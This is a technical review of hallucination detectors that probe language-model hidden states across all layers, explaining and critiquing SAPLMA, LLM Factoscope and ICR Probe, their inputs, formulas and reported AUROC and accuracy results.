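# Hallucination detectors trained on hidden states from every layer of a language model

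## Hidden states, probes and how a hallucination detector is scored

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model's answer is wrong. Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the term. Here it means an answer labelled in the dataset as false or as unsupported by a given source text. Some detectors look the answer up in outside sources. Others put the same question to the model many times and check whether the answers agree. Both approaches are slow. A faster approach is to train a small classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes anyway while producing an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the work uses models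 with downloadable weights.

Most early classifiers of this kind read a single layer of the model. *LLM Factoscope* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2023) presented one that reads every layer, and many later ones do too. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra layers improve detection, and by how much.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token separately, and researchers often describe it as a store of facts learned in training. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Zhang, Hu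 and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, write the step for one token as

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention block and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward block, which takes x(l−1) + a(l) as its input. The starting vector x(0) represents the token alone, before any layer has acted on it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by its output vocabulary matrix, which yields a score for every possible next token.

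Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Their account, like the equation above, leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real models. They point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. A single late hidden state may therefore already hold most of what the earlier layers computed, which would leave little for an all-layer detector to gain. But different layer outputs can add up to nearly the same final vector, so two answers can look alike at the end and still have different intermediate states. Only a detector that reads those intermediate states could tell such answers apart.

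An answer has many tokens, so its hidden states form a grid. For a toy model with three layers and the four-word answer "The capital is Hartford", counting each word as one token, the grid looks like this:

| | The | capital | is | Hartford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | x(3,1) | x(3,2) | x(3,3) | x(3,4) |
| Layer 2 | x(2,1) | x(2,2) | x(2,3) | x(2,4) |
| Layer 1 | x(1,1) | x(1,2) | x(1,3) | x(1,4) |

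Each cell of the grid holds a vector. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) compares the grid to an image in which each cell is a pixel and the vector's entries are its colour channels. With 50 layers, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per cell, the grid for one answer takes up about 0.2 gigabytes. Detectors have to shrink it, and much of the difference between them is in what information they discard.

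The column under "Hartford", read from the bottom up, is that token's layer trajectory. A row, read from left to right, is a token trajectory, the path of the hidden state from token to token at one fixed layer. Papers use the word "dynamics" for both. Zhang and colleagues use it for change from layer to layer. *HD-NDEs* (2025) uses it for the path from token to token, generally at the last layer, and motivates this approach with a pair of answers that differ in the middle and end in the same words. The hidden states of their final tokens are nearly identical, so a classifier that reads only the final token has little information to tell the answers apart. Reading more layers at that token and reading more tokens are different ways to address this problem.

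### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model's weights stay fixed. To build one, researchers run the model on texts and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They label each text as correct or incorrect, then train the probe to turn the saved hidden state into a score.

The standard example is SAPLMA, introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) and used as a baseline in many later papers. It takes the hidden state of a statement's final token at one layer and passes it through a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. A final unit outputs the probability that the statement is true. With 4,096 inputs, the network has about 1.1 million weights, compared with roughly seven billion in the models it reads.

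Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on 6,084 statements about six topics. Many came from tables of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in another element's number makes it false. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and they tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models. In OPT-6.7b the probe did best at layer 20, with an average accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.64 at the last layer. In Llama-2-7b it did best at layer 16, with 0.83 compared with 0.71 at the last layer. They also shuffled the labels to see whether the probe could memorise its training data. It fitted only 62.5% of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones, so memorisation alone does not account for the result.

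Some probes use outputs from inside a layer instead of its hidden state. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) notes that the ITI method uses the outputs of individual attention heads, while SAPLMA and several others use the output of the whole layer.

### AUROC

A probe produces a score, and the threshold chosen to turn that score into a verdict can affect accuracy a good deal. Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe at layer 28 classified 64% of them correctly. When they set the threshold using 30% of the sentences and tested on the rest, the same kind of probe reached 71%.

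For this reason most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Accuracy on the same scores changes with the threshold, from three of the five answers classified correctly at 0.5 to four at 0.35.

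An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A gain of 0.01 means one more pair in a hundred is ranked correctly. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a user would face at a given threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently in use.

### What the test data contain

The same score can also mean different things on different kinds of test data. Some test sets contain prewritten pairs of one correct and one false answer, and the experimenters feed both to the model. *HD-NDEs* uses such pairs, including statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" next to a minimally changed false version, and trivia questions that each come with one truthful and one hallucinated answer. The labels are clean and the classes balanced, but the model might never have produced the text it is given.

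With generated answers, the model writes its own response and the experimenters label it afterwards. Orgad and colleagues let the model answer freely, compare each response with the known answer and leave out refusals. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, first check for an exact match with the reference answer, then have a second language model judge the remaining cases. Such data are closer to real use but contain some labelling errors. They are also specific to one model, since another model would make different mistakes.

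Results from one kind of data may not hold on the other. On sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, SAPLMA's best layer was 28 instead of 20, and Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good explanation for the difference.

A detector's score also depends on how its test data relate to its training data. In an in-domain test, both come from the same dataset, which makes the test easier. How much easier depends on how the experimenters split the dataset. If they collect several answers to each question and split the data by answer, the same question may appear in both training and test data. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) measured the effect on ACT-ViT, the all-layer detector of Bar-Shalom and colleagues. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the question set TyDiQA-GP, AUROC was 0.87 with a split by answer and 0.83 with a split by question. A difference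 of that size could easily be mistaken for an improvement in detector design.

Cross-dataset transfer is a harder test, in which a detector is trained on one dataset and tested on another. SAPLMA's held-out topics are an intermediate case, because most of its statements share a few sentence patterns. Orgad and colleagues trained single-layer probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but the probes seldom beat a simple baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities, except between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had already reported poor transfer between tasks. It offers two possible explanations, that each probe learns quirks of its own training set or that no consistent hallucination signal exists. More varied training data would help only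 in the first case.

### Why one layer might not be enough

The most common argument for reading all layers is that nobody knows in advance which one is best. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that the best single layer is 14 for a Llama model, 16 for a Mistral model and 18 for a Qwen model. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which covers seven models, the best depth is 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small and 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) usually finds the best layer between the middle and the end of the network, though the exact layer depends on the model, the dataset and the test set-up. The choice of layer affects how well the detector performs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the worst of seven rules for picking a layer gave an average AUROC of 0.60 over five question-answering datasets,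 and the best gave 0.73.

This is primarily a reason to choose the layer well. The best rule in that comparison, which Wang and colleagues devised, needs no labelled answers. It estimates how many independent dimensions the hidden states occupy at each layer and picks the layer where this number first reaches a lasting peak. The chosen layer was usually close to the best one. The choice of token matters too. For Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues raised a probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 by moving it from the last token of the response to the token that contains the answer, although they needed a second model to find that token. The reported gain from an all-layer detector therefore depends heavily on which single-layer probe it is compared with.

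A stronger reason would be that different layers carry different information about the same error. The direct evidence for this is weak. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* averaged the predictions of probes at several well-chosen layers and beat the best single layer in all nine test conditions, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier hint in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, which introduced the MIND detector. They cut Wikipedia articles off just before a named entity, let Llama-2-13B-Chat continue the text, and labelled the continuation a hallucination if the right entity did not appear. They then trained a small network on 5,000 of these continuations and tested it on another 5,000. Its accuracy was 0.7054 when its input was the hidden state averaged over all tokens and all layers, and 0.6986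 when the average was over all tokens at the last layer alone.

The gap amounts to 34 continuations out of 5,000, about as much as chance alone could produce. It also reverses when the network uses only the last token, with the average over layers scoring 0.6986 and the last layer 0.7123. The best result, 0.7191, used only the last layer and combined its final token with the average over all tokens. Su and colleagues then built MIND on the last token of the last layer. Still, averaging is a crude way to use many layers, because it erases their order. If the evidence of an error lies in how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, an average would lose most of it.

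### The logit lens

One technique makes such change readable. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and named it the logit lens. A model normally applies its output vocabulary matrix W to the last hidden state only. The logit lens applies it to an intermediate one:

p(l) = softmax(W · x(l))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so p(l) is the next-token prediction after layer l. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which tends to keep the hidden states of different layers in a common format. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often produce nonsense, and a fairly good prediction forms around the middle layers. For a text that breaks off at "an aut", the top prediction at some layers was "oreceptor", which changed to "oregressive" in later layers.

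*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also found that the output can be hard to interpret even where the lens seems to work, because layers may represent the same feature differently. Detectors that rely on the logit lens have the same problems.

Hidden states from every layer show how a prediction forms. He et al. give the example of a model asked to name the director of *The Shining*. For the correct answer, "Stanley" moves up the ranking of candidate tokens after layer 22. In a non-factual answer, the rank of the token that the model finally produces is still fluctuating after layer 35. One example of each doesn't prove that errors generally follow this pattern. If they do, a probe at the last layer would receive only the final state, without the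 changes that led to it.

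## LLM Factoscope: neuron activations and early predictions from every layer

He et al. built LLM Factoscope to detect false answers from the way a prediction forms. They took the idea from the lie detector, which records physiological responses during questioning. Factoscope records four kinds of measurement at every layer of a language model and combines them to classify the answer as factual or non-factual.

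LLM Factoscope covers only the first word of each answer. The experimenters give the model a prompt that stops just before a fact, such as the name of the director of *The Shining*, and record what happens inside the model at the last token of the prompt. The activations at this token determine the first word of the answer, and the item counts as factual if that word matches the known answer. "Stanley" therefore counts as factual even if the model would go on to name Stanley Donen, who directed other films.

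Because of this timing, Factoscope can raise an alarm before the user sees the first word of the answer, whereas SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's single-layer probe, originally took its input from the last token of a finished statement.

### The four inputs

| Input | What it records at each layer | Network that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | How strongly each feed-forward neuron is active | ResNet18 |
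| Final output rank | The position of the eventual answer token among all candidates | GRU |
| Top-10 similarity | How closely the ten leading tokens resemble those of the adjacent layer | ResNet18 |
| Top-10 probabilities | The probabilities of the ten leading tokens | ResNet18 |

A neuron here is one unit inside a feed-forward block. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, define the activations of one layer's neurons as

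n(l) = GELU(W₁ · x(l) + b₁)

where x(l) is the layer's hidden state, W₁ and b₁ are weights that the model learned in training, and GELU is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Stacking the layers gives a map with one row per layer and one column per neuron. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 352,000 in all.

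According to He and colleagues, neurons activate more strongly when the answer is factual. Wang, Liu and colleagues later found no such difference when they compared factual and hallucinated outputs on two datasets, HaluEval for factual errors and CNNDM for outputs that depart from a source text. On both, the average activation values of the two groups overlapped. The entropy of the activations, which measures how evenly they are spread over the neurons, changed in nearly the same way across layers in both groups. Attention, however, was more dispersed in hallucinated outputs, particularly on HaluEval.

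That result makes overall activation strength an unlikely explanation for Factoscope's performance. It doesn't refute Factoscope, because its network takes the whole activation map as input, and two maps with the same average can still differ in individual neurons.

The other three inputs come from the logit lens, which turns each layer's hidden state into a next-token prediction. The rank input follows a single token, the one that the model finally produces. If y is that token and p(l) is the prediction at layer l, its rank is

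r(l) = 1 + the number of tokens with a higher probability than y in p(l)

When the model always outputs its most probable token, that token's rank at the last layer is 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Any useful information must therefore be in how the rank changes across the layers, such as the late rise of "Stanley" in the example of *The Shining*. The calculation tracks whichever token the model outputs, so the detector can run on questions without a reference answer.

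Factoscope rescales the rank before using it, but the formula printed in the paper is almost certainly wrong. At rank 2 it gives a value of about ten million, because the denominator is zero except for a tiny constant of the kind used to prevent division by zero. Anyone who reimplements the detector from this formula would therefore get an enormous spike in the input. The intended formula was probably close to 1/r, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2 and 0.1 at rank 10. This scale gives the most weight to movement near the top of the list, where a change of rank can change the answer.

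The similarity input takes account of the other candidates by comparing the leading tokens at adjacent layers. Suppose these are "directed", "film" and "by" at one layer, and "Stanley", "Steven" and "Ridley" at the next. The predictions have changed from words about films to names of directors, so the similarity is low. If the following layer holds mostly the same names, the similarity rises. This kind of comparison is necessary because the numbers that identify tokens are arbitrary, so token 5,000 need not be closer in meaning to token 5,001 than to token 20,000.

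The probabilities show how confident a prediction is, which ranks alone do not. "Stanley" has rank 1 if its probability is 0.9, but it can also have rank 1 with a probability of only 0.2 if every other candidate's probability is lower.

Three of the four inputs depend on the logit lens, so they should be less informative for models whose intermediate layers the lens decodes poorly. The activation map does not depend on the lens, but it is far larger and harder to interpret.

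### From measurements to a verdict

Factoscope uses a separate ResNet18, an 18-layer network designed to classify images, for each of the three inputs that form two-dimensional tables. The ranks form a sequence with one number per layer, and a GRU, a small recurrent network, processes them in order. Factoscope then combines the outputs of all four networks into a single vector, called an embedding.

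An image network is an odd choice for the activation map because its filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring rows are neighbouring layers, so patterns across rows can be meaningful. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, however, so adjacent columns are no more related than distant ones. The network can still learn useful patterns across columns because the order is the same for every prompt, but its design doesn't help it find them.

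He and colleagues trained the combined network as a Siamese network, meaning that the same network with the same weights processes several examples and learns from the distances between their embeddings. Each training step uses three items: an anchor a, a positive example p with the same label as the anchor, and a negative example n with the other label. The triplet margin loss is

L(a, p, n) = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

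where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the negative example lies further from the anchor than the positive one by at least the margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 0.4 to the positive example and 0.9 to the negative one give a loss of 0.5. Training then pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. If the negative example moves out to 1.6, the loss drops to zero and that triplet no longer changes the network.

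Factoscope's trained network outputs an embedding rather than a label. To judge a new answer, Factoscope compares the answer's embedding with those of a stored set of labelled examples, called the support set, and copies the label of the nearest example. In principle, a user could add examples from a new subject to the support set without retraining the network.

This procedure outputs a label, not a graded risk score, so the main results are accuracies, which cannot be compared with the AUROC values of later detectors. A score would be easy to derive, for instance by subtracting the distance to the nearest factual example from the distance to the nearest non-factual one. It would let users choose how many false alarms to accept.

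### Accuracy on familiar relations

The dataset has 247,246 items, half factual and half non-factual, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Each item belongs to a relation, a type of fact such as the link between a film and its director. He and colleagues tested six language models. Factoscope's accuracy ranged from 0.961 to 0.983. SAPLMA's ranged from 0.801 to 0.863, and that of a second baseline, which reads a single layer's activations, ranged from 0.785 to 0.888.

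Factoscope's lowest score on any model is seven points above the highest score of either baseline. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because even with a test set of 2,500 items, the standard error of SAPLMA's accuracy would be about 0.7 points.

It is less clear that the extra layers produced the gap, because Factoscope differs from SAPLMA in several other ways. It uses neuron activations and vocabulary predictions instead of hidden states, has a different training objective, and uses much larger networks. A standard ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so three have about 33 million, roughly thirty times as many as SAPLMA's network has when it is applied to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With a large training set, a bigger classifier may well do better on the same information.

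He and colleagues also tested variations of their detector. They added the four sub-models one by one, changed the number of top-ranked tokens taken from each layer (k), and replaced the ResNet and GRU networks with other types. The standard version has all four sub-models and k = 10. Every variant still uses all the layers, so these tests don't show how much the detector gains from having them all. A more direct test would train the same four networks on measurements from a few layers, then add the remaining layers step by step.

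### Paraphrases and held-out relations

Another doubt is whether the test data are independent of the training data. The prompts come from templates, and templates can express one fact in several ways, such as "The director of *The Shining* is" and "*The Shining* was directed by". If a random split puts one wording in the training data and the other in the test data, the detector is in effect tested on a question it was trained on. A model that answers "Stanley" to the first prompt will usually give the same answer to the second, and its activations for the two prompts are likely to be similar.

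Such an overlap would especially inflate Factoscope's score, because Factoscope copies the label of the nearest stored example. If the support set contains a paraphrase of the test prompt, that paraphrase may well be the nearest example, and the detector would then reuse the label already stored for the same question. Repeated facts could also raise SAPLMA's score, though a network of its size has less capacity to memorise them. Keeping all wordings of a fact on one side of the split would prevent this, much as splitting by question did for ACT-ViT.

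A detector can also take a second shortcut, which works without repeated facts, by recognising only the relation in the prompt. Suppose a language model answers 90% of prompts about capitals correctly and 10% of those about book authors, with equally many prompts of each kind. The dataset as a whole then has equal numbers of factual and non-factual answers, but a detector that labels every answer about a capital factual and every answer about an author non-factual reaches an accuracy of 0.9. Balancing the classes within each relation would remove this shortcut.

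Tests on held-out relations address both problems. Here He and colleagues left a relation out of training altogether and then tested the detector on it, so neither the individual facts nor the type of fact was familiar. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| | Familiar relations | Held-out relations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoscope | 0.975 | 0.833 | 0.142 |
| SAPLMA | 0.844 | 0.745 | 0.099 |
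| Factoscope's lead | 0.131 | 0.088 | 0.043 |

On held-out relations, Factoscope keeps about two thirds of its accuracy lead over SAPLMA, 8.8 percentage points compared with 13.1 on familiar relations. The change looks bigger as a ratio of error rates. Factoscope's error rate rises almost sevenfold, from 2.5% on familiar relations to 16.7% on held-out ones, while SAPLMA's rises from 15.6% to 25.5%. Factoscope therefore goes from making about one sixth as many errors as SAPLMA to making about two thirds as many.

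SAPLMA's held-out mean is plausible because it falls between the best-layer accuracies that Azaria and Mitchell measured on held-out topics for their two models. The baseline therefore does not appear unusually weak in this comparison, although a better choice of layer or token might have improved it.

Despite Factoscope's higher average, SAPLMA beats it on the held-out relations for StableLM, so Factoscope's lead on the other five models must average more than ten points. Factoscope still reached at least 0.961 on familiar relations for every model, including StableLM. Its inputs therefore clearly carried usable information there, but what it learned from them did not transfer as well. This counts against one possible explanation for the reversal, that the logit lens works poorly on StableLM.

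The held-out figures come from only three relations, too few for a precise estimate. For example, if accuracies on the three relations were 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, the average would be 0.833, but replacing the weakest relation with one at 0.90 would raise the average to 0.90. Testing six models does not solve this problem, because all six are tested on the same three relations, and an unusually easy or hard relation may affect them all.

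The held-out result is still the better guide to how Factoscope would perform on a new subject. It supports a real advantage over SAPLMA on most of the models tested, averaging roughly nine points, though the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. The accuracy of over 96% in the abstract is for what the paper calls a "custom-collected factual detection dataset".

Even the prompts for a held-out relation follow a template and ask for a short fact. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) examined how well results from similar artificial data carry over. It built more plausible true and false sentences from tables, and used the language models' own output to derive true-false datasets from question-answering collections. For the two open models it studied, it only partly confirmed earlier findings, and generalisation to the model-generated data remained difficult. Factoscope's labels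 come from each model's own answers, which is a strength compared with prewritten statements, but its prompts are still much more uniform than the questions people ask.

### One-word answers and longer text

Factoscope always examines the last token of the prompt, where the next word is the one that matters, but most answers that people want checked are longer than a word. In a paragraph, the facts are scattered among words such as "the" and "which", whose predictions can be unsettled simply because many continuations would be acceptable. A rank that fluctuates until a late layer may then indicate a free choice of wording rather than an error.

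Wang, Liu and colleagues describe several ways to go from tokens to a whole response. One of their features takes the worst rank that any token of the response has at a given layer, which extends Factoscope's rank input to longer text. Another option is to judge each token separately and flag the response if any of them looks hallucinated, but small error rates then add up. If a detector judges each fact correctly 97.5% of the time and its errors are independent, a response with ten correct facts has a 78% chance of not being flagged. At 83.3%, Factoscope's mean accuracy on held-out relations, that chance is only 16%.

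Applying the logit lens to all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per token, compared with about 6.6 billion for the model's ordinary computation. This adds little computation when the detector uses only one token per prompt. Applying it to every token of a long answer would add more than half to the computation needed to generate that answer, even before counting the ResNets.

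*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides some evidence on how well other detectors work on longer text. It tested 22 methods, not including Factoscope. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains with freely generated answers, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of about 0.91. On RAGTruth, where models write responses based on source passages and human experts mark the errors, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing.

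Free generation alone therefore does not make a single-layer probe fail. RAGTruth differs from Factoscope's data in both text length and kind of error, because a response can contradict its source passage even when the model remembers every relevant fact correctly. The *PARALLAX* results do not separate the effects of these two differences. Either would be a problem for Factoscope, whose training examples all involve a model recalling one fact and starting to name it.

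## ICR Probe: what attention and feed-forward blocks add at each layer

ICR Probe, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, takes one number per layer as input, or 32 in all for Llama-3-8B, while Factoscope's classifier takes hundreds of thousands of numbers per answer. Each number is designed to show whether the attention or the feed-forward block dominates the change a layer makes to a token's hidden state when it adds to the residual stream. Zhang's team tried this balance as a sign of hallucination because earlier research had suggested a link between it and how well a model performs.

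### From an update to a score

The calculation starts with the update that layer l makes to token i:

Δx_i(l) = x_i(l) − x_i(l−1) = a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where a_i(l) is the attention output and m_i(l) is the feed-forward output. An obvious measure would be the attention block's share of this sum. Zhang and colleagues reject it because the feed-forward block takes the attention output as part of its input. A large feed-forward output may therefore be a newly retrieved fact, or it may only reinforce what attention has just brought in, and the share would be the same in both cases.

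Instead, they compare the direction of the update with the attention scores. They project the update on the hidden state of every context token j:

p_ij = (Δx_i · x_j) / ‖x_i‖

The result is large when the update points the same way as x_j. Softmax turns these projections into one set of weights. A second set of weights comes from the attention scores of token i, averaged over all the attention heads in the layer. The ICR Score (for "Information Contribution to Residual Stream") is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets, calculated over the k context tokens with the highest attention, with k = 20 in the main experiments. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

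JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_j log₂(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ Q_j log₂(Q_j / M_j)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

Suppose there are three context tokens and the projections are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The score then depends on the attention weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | ICR Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
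| Projection weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Attention close to the projection | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Attention far from the projection | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.365 |

In the last row, M is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The first sum is 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0 + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.565 − 0.2 = 0.365. The second sum has the same value because P and Q mirror each other.

The published definition is unclear about which vector's length to divide by. The equation and the algorithm in the appendix both use ‖x_i‖, the length of the updated token's own vector, but the sentence explaining the equation defines ‖x_j‖, the length of the context token's vector. The choice affects the score. If two context tokens' vectors point in the same direction as the update and one is three times as long as the other, dividing by ‖x_j‖ gives them equal weight, while dividing by ‖x_i‖ can give the longer one 88% of the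 weight and the shorter one 12%. The paper calls p_ij a "projection length", which in ordinary geometry would mean dividing by ‖x_j‖. But ‖x_i‖ appears in both the equation and the algorithm, so it is more likely to be the version used to produce the results.

The other unclear detail is whether the weights are rescaled to add up to 1 after the top k tokens are selected. The algorithm applies softmax to all the tokens, keeps k of them and calculates the divergence, with no rescaling step. Without that step, the score also depends on how much of each distribution lies outside the selected tokens.

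### What a high score means

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score to mean that the update comes mostly from attention, and a high score to mean that it comes mostly from the feed-forward block. They argue that attention passes on information from the context tokens, so an update that comes mostly from attention should point towards the tokens that receive the most attention.

The ICR Score doesn't reliably show whether an update came from attention or from the feed-forward block, because an attention head multiplies the context tokens' hidden states by learned matrices before adding them, which can change their direction. Take two context tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the head swaps the two coordinates and the feed-forward block adds nothing. The update is then (0.1, 0.9), which points mainly towards the token with little attention.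 If x_i has length 1, the ICR Score is about 0.29. Following the paper's interpretation, a reader would attribute this update to the feed-forward block, although it came entirely from attention. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a feed-forward block can add a vector that happens to point towards the most attended tokens.

The score also depends on the size of the update. If both blocks in the three-token example doubled their output and nothing else changed, the projections would double too, and softmax would turn them into weights of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The attention weights would still be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score would rise from 0.010 to 0.098, even though each block's share of the update stayed the same.

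The measured scores also fit poorly with the research that motivated them. In Qwen2.5, the average score is low in layers 0 to 3, peaks around layers 10 to 15 and falls again after layer 21. The paper interprets this as attention dominating the early and late layers and feed-forward blocks dominating the middle. But its background section cites a study of arithmetic in language models by Stolfo and colleagues that found roughly the reverse, with feed-forward blocks most influential in the early and late layers and attention in the middle. Both patterns could be right because the tasks differ, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the score measures what its name suggests. A more direct test would be to remove a layer's feed-forward output and check whether the score falls.

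The score can still help detect errors even if this interpretation is wrong. Its average profile across layers is nearly the same on all four of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, which makes it a convenient feature for a classifier. On HaluEval, the best single layer of Qwen2.5, layer 11, reaches an AUROC of 0.769 without a trained classifier.

### A very small probe

To classify an answer, ICR Probe averages each layer's scores over the answer's tokens, which gives one number per layer. A network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units then turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, this network has 15,873 weights and biases, plus a few hundred normalisation parameters.

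Zhang and colleagues compare this with 110,000 parameters for SAPLMA, citing Azaria and Mitchell. That figure is about ten times too low, since SAPLMA has roughly 1.1 million weights, 1,048,576 of them in its first layer. A misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation. On Llama-3-8B, ICR Probe is about 75 times smaller than SAPLMA rather than seven or eight times. If the experiments did use a 110,000-parameter version, the baseline was much narrower than the original and the comparison is less fair.

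The classifier is small, but computing its input scores requires the hidden states of all the context tokens and the attention scores of every head in every layer, which fast implementations of attention avoid storing. SAPLMA, by comparison, needs only one hidden state.

The probe's depth mattered. On Gemma-2 and TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.641 with one layer, 0.740 with two, 0.789 with three, 0.800 with four and 0.801 with five. The standard probe counts as having four layers, so the count seems to include the output layer, and the one-layer version would be a plain logistic regression. The algorithm in the appendix, however, describes the probe as a logistic regression, so a programmer who followed it literally might lose about 16 points of AUROC. The algorithm also treats the output as the probability of a hallucination, while the main text treats it as the probability of a correct answer.

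### Results against SAPLMA

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on three models and four question-answering datasets. They drew 10,000 examples from each dataset, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. Besides SAPLMA, the baselines included semantic entropy probes (SEP), which are linear probes trained to predict from a single answer's hidden states how much the meaning would vary if the model answered the same question repeatedly. The AUROC values were:

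| Model | Dataset | ICR Probe | SAPLMA | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | HaluEval | 0.8436 | 0.8101 | 0.6429 |
| | SQuAD | 0.8142 | 0.7175 | 0.6417 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.8409 | 0.8193 | 0.6356 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.8001 | 0.7751 | 0.7834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 0.8003 | 0.7799 | 0.6578 |
| | SQuAD | 0.7456 | 0.6929 | 0.6363 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.7917 | 0.7750 | 0.6470 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.7684 | 0.8225 | 0.7520 |
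| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 0.7603 | 0.7238 | 0.7378 |
| | SQuAD | 0.7634 | 0.7107 | 0.7201 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.7982 | 0.7701 | 0.6541 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.7325 | 0.7650 | 0.7116 |

ICR Probe beats SEP in all twelve comparisons, by an average of about 10 points. But ICR Probe and SAPLMA are both trained on correctness labels, while SEP is trained only to predict variation in meaning, so the margin over SEP is less impressive than it sounds.

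ICR Probe beats SAPLMA in ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average gain of about 2.5 AUROC points across all twelve. The gain averages 6.7 points on SQuAD, where Gemma-2 shows the largest single gain, 9.7 points, and about 1.1 points on the other three datasets. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA leads by 5.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.3 points for Llama-3. With 2,000 test answers and roughly balanced classes, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about one point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the SQuAD results but could explain some of the two-point gains.

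SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset, whereas the TriviaQA version used here supplies no source passage. A score that depends on how an answer uses its context may be more informative when that context includes a passage. This would be consistent with the paper's account of attention and feed-forward blocks, but any other context-sensitive feature could show the same effect.

Part of the advantage may come from tuning. Zhang and colleagues report their tests of network depth and of k on Gemma-2. The average gain over SAPLMA is also largest on that model, at 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 on Llama-3 and 0.9 on Qwen2.5. In the tests of k, using 20 tokens scored about 1.5 points higher on average than using all of them.

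The comparison with the SAPLMA baseline is also open to doubt. The paper says SAPLMA reads "specific layers" but doesn't name them. ICR Probe averages over the whole answer, whereas the original SAPLMA reads one token. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that the choice of layer can change a single-layer probe's AUROC by more than ten points, and Orgad and colleagues found the same for the choice of token. ICR Probe's average gain of 2.5 points is small by comparison.

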